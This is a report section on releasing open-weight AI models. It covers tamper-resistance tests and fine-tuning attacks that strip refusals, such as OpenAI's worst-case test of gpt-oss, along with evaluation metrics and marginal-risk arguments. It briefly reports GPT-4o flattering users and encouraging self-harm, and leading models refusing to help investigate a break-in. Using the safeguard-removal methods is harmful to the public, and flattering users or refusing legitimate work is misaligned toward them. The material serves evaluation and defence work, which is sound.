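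When developers withhold a component, anyone modifying the model needs more skill and computing power to rebuild the missing part or find a substitute. How much more depends on what else is available. Other open speech generators already copy voices, so leaving voice copying out of one more model protects people mainly from casual misuse. It also deprives honest users of the feature, including patients who want a synthetic version of their own voice before they lose it to illness.

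A developer can also split the model, publishing most of it and running the remaining layers on its own server. The user then needs the server for every answer, so this isn't an open-weight release in the usual sense, and the constant traffic slows the model down. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that researchers don't yet understand well how the difficulty grows with the sizes of the model and the hidden part. Encrypting the released weights so that they run only with the developer's help is possible in principle, but existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Qwen3-Omni's Talker alone has 3 billion.

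### Diagrams, scans and recorded lectures

Nearly all measurements of how well safeguards survive fine-tuning come from text models. Keeping knowledge out of a model may work better across modalities than refusal, which is often weaker for speech and images than for text. If the backbone never learned a fact, it can't supply that fact whether the question arrives as text, speech or a photograph. This is an inference from how the models work, and it holds only if the fact was missing from all the training data.

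Dangerous material is harder to filter out of multimodal training data. A text filter can delete a paper on a dangerous procedure and leave a scan of it in the image data. A diagram may show how to assemble equipment without containing any of the filter's keywords. A recorded lecture may contain everything in the deleted paper, plus remarks the speaker never wrote down. Casper and colleagues list filtering across modalities as an unsolved problem.

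For speech, the obvious remedy is to transcribe the recordings and filter the transcripts, and the computing is affordable. By the rules used earlier, running a 600-million-parameter audio encoder over a million hours of speech takes about 200 H100-hours, or $800, and generating the transcripts might multiply that several times. But transcripts miss what the speaker draws or points at, and transcription errors are most likely in the rare technical terms that a keyword list depends on.

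Images are harder to filter than text. Software can read the words in a scan, but a diagram has to be described before a text filter can assess it, and an automatic caption such as "laboratory apparatus with labelled parts" gives the filter almost no useful information. A classifier that judges the picture directly would need examples labelled by experts, as the text classifier did. The developer also has to filter the data used in later training. Many multimodal models start from a finished text model, and even if that model was carefully filtered, it can learn the missing subject from unfiltered pictures and recordings in the next stage.

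The dangerous information in models of proteins and DNA also isn't ordinary text, and their developers already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. It treats the durability of such filters as something to measure separately, because the findings from language models may not apply.

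Unlearning and tamper-resistant training probably carry over to other modalities less well than filtering does. Both change how the model responds to particular internal vectors, which developers usually compute from text. Li and colleagues found that safety for images involves at least ten times as many internal directions as safety for text, which suggests that a defence trained on written requests would leave gaps. A developer who uses either method should train on spoken and pictured versions of the dangerous material too, then attack the model in each modality.

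The table rates each safeguard for three kinds of user: a museum or clinic that tests and repairs its model, one that fine-tunes on harmless data and never tests, and a group that wants to remove the safeguard. Every rating would be less certain for images and audio.

| Safeguard | Honest modifier who tests | Careless modifier | Hostile modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Useful, and safety examples can restore it | Weak, because harmless data can erode it | Very weak; removal costs cents to a few dollars |
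| Filtering before pretraining | Strong, but hinders legitimate work on the subject | Strong; harmless text did not restore the knowledge | Moderate; the group needs specialist data, or can put the knowledge in the prompt |
| Filtering late in training, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Small benefit | Small benefit; durability unmeasured | Weak; most of the hacking skill remained |
| Suppression during pretraining | Promising, with some loss in neighbouring subjects | Probably similar to filtering | Up to 20 times the fine-tuning that filtering alone requires, in models of up to 1 billion parameters |
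| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Useful if repeated after fine-tuning | Weak; harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking | Weak; dozens to several hundred steps |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Costs fluency and general ability | Uncertain | Weak in later tests |
| Self-degrading training | Keeps general ability, but gives irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Similar, in the developers' tests | Uncertain; a failed attempt leaves the original copy intact |
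| Watermark in the weights | Helps to label output honestly | May fade unnoticed | Weak; another generator avoids it |
| Withheld component | Loses the feature | Strong; the feature is absent | Moderate, or weak where another open model supplies the part |

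## Testing a model as others could modify it

OpenAI's open-weight text model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test of long answers about biological threats because it refused every question. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown that it refuses, but not what it could do once someone modified it.

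OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open release should cover a reasonable range of changes a hostile party could make to the model. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. However, Thinking Machines describes such a test for Inkling, released in July 2026.

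### The procedure

No standard procedure exists yet, but the evidence on images, audio and safeguards points to six steps.

1. Fix the modification budgets before seeing any results. Each budget needs an amount of money, time, skill and data, taken from the threat model. A museum might have $100 and its own recordings, while a fraud ring might have a few hundred dollars and a coding agent. An evaluator who sets the budget afterwards may be tempted to stop searching while the model still looks safe.
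2. Test the released model without filters or a system prompt. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, ordinary tasks and questions that reveal dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken safety, so the evaluator should also test a compressed copy, which is what many people will download.
3. Fine-tune copies on the kinds of harmless data that honest users are likely to have, and repeat every test. Several datasets are better than one, because the damage varies so much with the data.
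4. Run a worst-case fine-tuning test. A capable team tries to remove the model's refusals and, separately, to improve its dangerous capabilities, using the whole hostile budget and more than one method.
5. Repeat the tests in text, images and audio, and in combinations of them, with the same requests each time. This applies to every version of the model, since training on text can change how a model responds to speech.
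6. Report safety and ability together for every version, along with the number of runs and the budget. Researchers variously measure attacks in tokens, training steps, computation or effort, so a report should give as many of these as it can.

Step 3 benefits from a control. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two harmless sets of questions and answers, and then on the same questions with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers did much less damage. If a clinic's data weakens refusals but training on the model's own answers to the same questions doesn't, the cause is probably something new in the data rather than the training itself.

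Step 4 produces a model that nobody should release. The team should keep it on machines that few people can access, run any hacking tasks against simulated systems, limit who reads its answers, and delete the copies once the results are final. OpenAI kept its modified weights private and described its methods only in outline.

### Measuring the safety gap

A model can help someone do harm only if it has the relevant knowledge and is willing to share it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore multiply the two:

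effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability as released

To measure accuracy, they used WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions. The questions cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but most are harmless in themselves. They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't lower its score. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of another model. A direct test would use dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

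They then removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while modified ones answered up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by that upper rate gives a score of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. As released, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, so testing only those versions would not have shown that the larger models are more dangerous.

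A model with no relevant knowledge can still score above zero on this measure. Each question has four options, so it would get about 25% right by guessing. If it also answered 95% of dangerous requests, it would score 0.24. An evaluator should report the accuracy beside the gap and compare that accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage to a model's writing. Fine-tuning lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another way of removing safeguards, which needs no training, left quality almost unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger, because a model may be worse at answering dangerous requests than its score on harmless questions suggests.

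### Following a model through an attack

The safety gap compares two versions of a model but doesn't measure how the model changed between them. One model might resist fine-tuning for 400 steps and another for only 50, yet both could end with the same score. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead tests a model before an attack and after every 100 steps, up to 500.

They define safety as 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Capability is its mean accuracy on three general tests, called MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. At training step t, the tamper resistance score (TRS) is the product of the two, and the tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under that score over the whole attack, which lasts T steps:

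TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Suppose an invented model gradually recovers dangerous knowledge but keeps its general ability:

| Step | Safety | Capability | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area:

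TRI ≈ 100 × (0.42/2 + 0.36 + 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24/2) = 147

The published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently counted the whole attack as one unit of time. On that scale, the invented model scores 0.294 (147 divided by 500 steps).

Suppose a second model has a safety of 0.90 and a capability of 0.15 throughout. It looks much safer than the first, but its TRI is only 0.135. A Llama 3 model trained with the tamper-resistant method TAR had similar scores. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144, and its TRI of 0.145 was the lowest of the 11 models. (The paper's text gives 0.161, which would still be the lowest.) A safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. It had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test could score.

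TRI does not distinguish resistance to tampering from a lack of knowledge. A small model that never knew much biology gets a good safety score from the start, which may help explain why a 1.7-billion-parameter model came second. Small differences in score also mean little, because each test used only 100 questions. Changing one training setting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.314 to 0.292, more than the gap between the best defended Llama (0.321) and the undefended one (0.316). Those two also started from different versions of Llama 3, so the comparison is weak evidence that the defence worked.

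The budget was also small. Each attack processed at most about 8 million tokens, which would cost less than $2 for an 8-billion-parameter model by the earlier formula. The curve is useful for finding when a safeguard fails, but a good score on it is weak evidence that the safeguard would withstand an attacker with a few hundred dollars.

### A broader search for weaknesses

*TamperBench* covers more attacks and looks for the worst result each can produce. It tested 21 text models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. Two of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal vectors while it runs. It tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, or 7,560 in all.

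Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. Among the configurations that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the benchmark kept the one whose answers scored highest. This limit excludes models that comply with harmful requests but are too degraded to be useful.

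Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The worst scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial with one common attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than hostile attacks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 0.35 and 0.85 respectively. Both averages use the most harmful configurations found, so a typical clinic's fine-tuning would probably do less damage than the 0.35 average.

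The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. SDD is meant to make a model stop working after harmful fine-tuning, but the average score after hostile attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both models for which the paper gives this comparison. The attacks evidently removed refusals without triggering the loss of ability. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

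A hostile group could afford a search like this, since 40 attempts at each of nine attacks would cost $360 at a dollar per attempt. An evaluator who tries one published attack with its default settings is therefore simulating a much less persistent opponent than the fraud ring could be. However, *TamperBench* measured only whether models refuse, and only in text, so its results don't show whether attackers could restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out.

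### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed a much richer attacker, with technical experts, good software for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The attacker could collect specialist data but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance in biology, with access to web search, and in hacking, with access to a computer terminal.

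| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation | About level with o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts, even after training aimed at this skill |
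| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help that would let a novice create a known biological threat. Its safety advisory group concluded that the modified model didn't reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. The researchers found that another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most biology tests.

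The hacking results show why an evaluator should ask what limits a model. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't improve its performance. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. Training on 264 hacking puzzles didn't correct these general weaknesses, but a better base model might not have them. The result applies to gpt-oss in August 2025 and isn't grounds for reassurance about a later model.

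The test also checked OpenAI's data filtering, which had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pretraining. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been filtered in the same way. The remaining half was evidently enough for the model to learn from, which may explain why this filter was so much less effective than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

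Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their specialist datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try further pretraining on the filtered-out documents. They also compared the modified gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably exaggerates its small lead over them.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

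Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, so its developer, Thinking Machines, had more to test. The company describes internal tests for dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful content in different kinds of input. The harmful-content tests paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. A pair might be two questions about the same photograph of a kitchen knife, one about hurting someone and the other about sharpening the blade. A model that refuses everything would do well on the first question but fail the second.

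Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI checked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

The company then fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons-related and cyber capabilities. It found that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

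In this test, Thinking Machines considered a less ambitious attacker than OpenAI did. It trained its versions to comply, but doesn't describe training them to become more capable. The result is therefore much more informative about a fraud ring that only wants to remove refusals than about a well-funded group trying to improve the model. The company also doesn't say how the modified versions responded to images or speech, where a multimodal model might have weaknesses that gpt-oss couldn't have.

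It published no figures for the modified versions or for individual languages and kinds of input. The 17 languages and three kinds of input make 51 combinations, and an overall result in line with other models could hide a serious weakness in one combination. The programmer Simon Willison said Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories. OpenAI published its scores without revealing its training methods, so security doesn't seem a good reason to leave scores out.

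Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give scores for the models as released. A higher score is better in every column.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |

*TamperBench* also uses StrongREJECT, but there a higher score means more harmful answers, so readers must check which direction is safer before comparing reports. StrongREJECT scores also differ little among current models as released. All nine in Inkling's card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, whereas their scores on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts ranged from 36.0% to 96.0%. A model that refuses nearly every plain request may still answer one presented as role-play, a weakness the card reports in Inkling.

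### When a good score misleads

Evaluators often have only text tests to choose from. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the vast majority of more than 200 known AI safety evaluations concentrate on text. A text test can miss most of the damage from fine-tuning on images, as it would have with Gemma3-4B. Converting an existing test into speech and pictures takes little work, since software can read the requests aloud or draw the words as an image. Testing harmful scenes without any words still requires separate examples.

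A test with too small a budget can make a weak defence look excellent. In one experiment, *TamperBench* tuned a defence called Booster against a mild attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would mislead users, because Booster might help a clinic whose data contains a few bad examples but would barely hinder a hostile group.

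The choice of attack settings can also mislead because two models that give identical answers may respond differently to the same training. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1, but with the simplest form of training, a small step changes the second model's output about 50 times as much. If both were tested at a single step size, the first model would look far more resistant, although an attacker could take larger steps.

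*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this idea to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. It reports that changing how an unfiltered model's weights are expressed can reproduce the filtered models' apparent resistance with little compute. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once a test allows for this. This seriously challenges the best evidence for durable filtering. The finding that the filtered models lacked the knowledge when training ended still stands, but their resistance to later fine-tuning is much less certain. Anyone testing a filtered model should search for effective attack settings separately for the filtered and unfiltered versions.

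Damage to a model can also make it look more dangerous than it is. When *TamperBench* dropped its limit on how much ability a model could lose, the configuration that made Qwen3-8B most compliant cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to any request but give little useful help. The TAR model, by contrast, looked safe because it could hardly answer at all. Reporting ability scores alongside safety scores reveals both problems.

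### Scores that change from run to run

Even a well-designed test can give different results when repeated. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small text models on two harmless datasets, running each combination five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 versions and gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

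A safeguard that did nothing could appear to prevent a ninth of the harmful answers if a developer fine-tuned one model with it and one without, and got those two scores. The finding that fine-tuning weakened safety was much more reliable, because harmfulness rose well above the original model's in every case.

Scores also changed when the researchers repeated the test on a single finished model. Most applications let a model choose its words partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how much. At a temperature of 0.7, the same model could refuse a request once and comply the next time. Testing at zero temperature removes this variation but can miss answers that ordinary users will see. For the Llama models, average harmfulness was somewhat higher at 0.7.

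The judge adds further uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues used a model to label the answers, and its agreement with human judgements was 81% on a scale that corrects for chance. It decided only whether an answer complied, not how harmful it was. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, one model made a mild remark about the economy and another produced a list of abuse, but the judge counted both as compliance. Reading a sample of answers would reveal such differences in harm.

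Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating runs despite the cost and reporting all the settings. This is affordable for a small modification, since five of the museum's 36-cent runs cost less than $2. Repeating a million-dollar attack five times is unrealistic, but the evaluator can still run it once, test the resulting model several times, and report that the results come from a single training run.

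### A sample report

The table below shows how an evaluator might report results for an invented 12-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. The three budgets are $0, $100 with harmless data, and $20,000 with harmful data and an expert team. Each figure in the first results column is the average of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. For the $20,000 budget, the table shows the most harmful configuration that kept at least 90% of the model's original ability.

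| Budget | Input | Harmful requests answered (JSR) | Harmless requests refused | Ordinary questions correct | Questions on dangerous subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, as released | Text | 3% (2–4) | 6% | 71% | 52% |
| $0, as released | Images | 9% (7–11) | 8% | 66% | 49% |
| $0, as released | Audio | 14% (11–17) | 5% | 63% | 47% |
| $100, harmless data | Text | 5% (3–9) | 5% | 71% | 52% |
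| $100, harmless data | Images | 12% (8–19) | 7% | 65% | 49% |
| $100, harmless data | Audio | 38% (21–55) | 3% | 64% | 47% |
| $20,000, hostile | Text | 96% (94–98) | 1% | 70% | 58% |
| $20,000, hostile | Images | 94% (90–97) | 1% | 65% | 54% |
| $20,000, hostile | Audio | 95% (92–97) | 1% | 62% | 51% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions stays within about a point of the released model's for each kind of input, so fine-tuning hasn't broken the model and the other columns are worth comparing.

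After harmless fine-tuning, the text JSR rises from 3% to 5%, but the ranges overlap and the change could be chance. The audio JSR rises from 14% to 38%, and the lowest of the five runs is above the highest for the released model. Testing with text alone would not have revealed this increase. A museum that plans to fine-tune this model should expect to repair and retest its responses to speech.

When fine-tuned with the hostile budget, the model almost never refuses, whatever the type of input. Its accuracy on text questions about dangerous subjects rises only from 52% to 58%, so most of the measured knowledge was already in the released model. Whether 58% is worrying depends partly on how other downloadable models score. The report should include the best of them, tested in the same way, because the comparison also matters for the release decision.

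The safety gap is 0.96 × 0.58 − 0.03 × 0.52, or about 0.54, for text and 0.95 × 0.51 − 0.14 × 0.47, or about 0.42, for audio. The audio gap is smaller partly because the released model already answers more harmful requests when they are spoken, so a small gap does not indicate good safeguards.

If the team had run out of time before testing images under the hostile budget, it would have needed to mark those cells "not tested", because a reader may take a blank for a pass. The table also omits requests that combine a photograph with speech, which several models have refused least reliably. It should list those as "not tested" too.

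## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

A developer with test results like those of the invented 12-billion-parameter model has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but it mostly has to choose among them without outside guidance. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says release decisions rest solely on developers' judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

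### Six options

| Option | What the developer still controls | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Its own later versions, but no copy that others have downloaded | Nothing |
| Staged release | Who has access, until the weights go out | Time, unless they are in the chosen group |
| Smaller version | The larger model | Performance on harder tasks |
| Weights without one component | The missing part | The feature, or the ability to run it themselves |
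| Hosted fine-tuning only | The weights, filters, logs and accounts | Privacy, offline use and any guarantee that the model stays available |
| No release | Everything | The model, and the chance to check the developer's claims about it |

Losing control of the weights matters most when a fault is discovered after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testing after the update showed that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

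A staged release lets a few people find such faults first. The Chinese company Z.ai tried this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained on hacking exercises. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, and that it beat the closed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

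Two weeks is very little time to repair software. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai's public ledger already listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The delay gave some defenders extra time to prepare, but it didn't change what the weights could do once released. Altered copies were on Hugging Face by November.

Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller multimodal model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A developer needs test results for each size it publishes, because a smaller model isn't always safer. Flash scored higher than the far larger Kimi K3 as an agent that fine-tunes other models. Thinking Machines released its larger model first and held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing them, Axios reported.

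Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of what they want from open weights, because they can train the model on their own data. But a clinic, for example, would have to send its patients' photographs to another company, which could raise its prices or withdraw the model. Hosting doesn't rule out misuse either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can also override a model's safety training through a fine-tuning service, though the provider at least has a chance to notice and close the account.

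A developer that withholds a model's weights can always release them later. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse and released it later that year. In 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its hacking ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites this as an example of a company crossing a high threshold and not releasing publicly. One drawback of withholding weights is that it hinders research. Researchers used models with accessible weights to learn how easily refusals disappear.

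Tse and colleagues match these options to three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for the altered versions that people are likely to make, so the developer can publish the full weights. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts access, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They would move an open model into a stricter zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can filter or monitor an open model after release. They also warn against judging risk by what the average user can do, since altered versions spread.

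The framework leaves the boundaries between zones to an overall judgement and gives no numbers specific to open models. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which presents the GLM-5.3 release as a good example, so it isn't independent evidence that two weeks were enough.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers that publish weights often defend the decision by pointing to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

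marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows for several, including the world as it is and a world in which the developer offers the same model only through a hosted service. Developers also choose a date for the baseline, often without saying so. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline with only the technology of, say, 2023 from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A release may add almost no risk compared with the open models of July 2026 but a great deal compared with what people had in 2023.

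OpenAI judged gpt-oss by two standards. The first was its own "High" threshold, which doesn't change just because a competitor releases something, and the modified model stayed below it. The second was a comparison with existing models. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene once the weights were out. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what was available. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

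### Thinking Machines' case for opening Inkling

Thinking Machines makes a fuller argument in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, beginning with the public benefits. The company argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the model themselves. Every model also carries its developer's assumptions, and open weights let others inspect and change them. Without strong open models, the company warns, only a few laboratories might know how to train and run AI.

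It weighs this against misuse and the fact that a release is permanent. It recommends widening access in steps and choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each one. A small group might use the model through a hosted service first, followed by the public under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning and full access for vetted researchers can come before anyone downloads the weights. The steps need not end in a release, and a model the company holds back can become safer to publish as defences improve.

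Support for defenders would improve those defences. Early access lets them patch their systems before attackers have the same tool, and fine-tuning access lets them build their own tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Thinking Machines also promised grants for safety research on its fine-tuning service, Tinker.

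For Inkling, the company relied mainly on marginal risk. Results from its own tests, from the four outside organisations and from the versions it had fine-tuned to comply all suggested that Inkling was in line with existing open models. Models of similar or greater strength in the dangerous subjects were already public. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed.

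The reasoning is sensible for text but harder to assess for audio, because the best-known open models of mid-2026 don't take sound. In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines compares it with five other open models, none of which has a score on any of the three audio tests. A model can have many equals in text but few or none in speech, so a developer has to work out the marginal risk separately for each kind of input. The company considered whether Inkling's several modalities could make harmful capability easier to use, but published no figures on this.

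Inkling didn't go through the public stages either, since its weights and hosted fine-tuning became available on the same day. Thinking Machines followed its plan more closely in November, when it offered Inkling 2 Small on Tinker before publishing the weights. The company earns money from Tinker, so a stage of hosted fine-tuning also suits its business. More importantly, it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process. Without those criteria, "the most open option the evidence supports" depends on what the developer finds convincing at the time.

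### Small steps that nobody adds up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous capability, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most 3 points more than the best one already public. If each release gains the full 3 points, the eighth will score 64% without breaking the rule. If the developers had instead agreed to stay within 10 points of the original 40%, the fourth release, at 52%, would have broken the limit.

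The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial total. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls this "risk creep". The forum's members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so these companies acknowledge the problem.

*marginal risk is bs*, a polemical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller, more frequent steps. Increases from different developers also add up. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. One could cap how fast the total rises, but the essay's author had seen nobody propose this.

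A reader of the essay replied with an example about systems far more dangerous than today's open models, in which any one of three developers could cause a catastrophe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The reader meant to correct the essay's arithmetic, since overlapping risks don't simply add. But the example also shows how judging a step by the risk it adds can justify that step in a situation almost anyone would call intolerable.

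Judging risk relative to competitors also lets the least careful company set the standard. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to such comparisons. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Even OpenAI's threshold is flexible. If another developer releases a model above "High" without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy lets it relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it remains more protective than the other developer.

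Williams and colleagues also list conditions that must hold for a second risky model to add no risk of misuse. Hostile users have to know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. The last condition often fails for multimodal models. A fraud ring could write its scripts with one open model and use another to understand what a pensioner says on the phone.

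The marginal-risk argument applies even less well to accidents, because they become more common as more people are exposed. If the clinic's patients had no AI adviser before, the clinic's model is no less harmful to them just because another model also gives dangerous advice about overdoses. Marginal risk could justify releasing a model with weak safeguards only if its users would otherwise have used something equally bad.

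### When holding back achieves little

The best argument against withholding the weights is that if an equally capable model is already free to download, a hostile group will use that instead, while clinics, museums and researchers lose something useful. Fixed limits are also hard for one company to keep. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a developer bound to 2023 standards could fall behind others with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

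Releasing weights also helps defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading US models refused to help because of their guardrails. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* asks evaluators to anticipate how defences will change. There is also a case for releasing models that trail the best closed ones, because people have had time to learn what such models can do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that the risks of such models are better understood, although it argues against keeping open models behind.

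These replies are strong when the existing model is as capable as the new one. To test that, the developer has to fine-tune the competitor's model in the same way as its own, which Wallace and colleagues didn't do, and compare the two on every kind of input. They are much weaker when the new model is better at something. None of the open models Z.ai tested it against matched GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, so withholding its weights for longer could have achieved more than withholding Inkling's.

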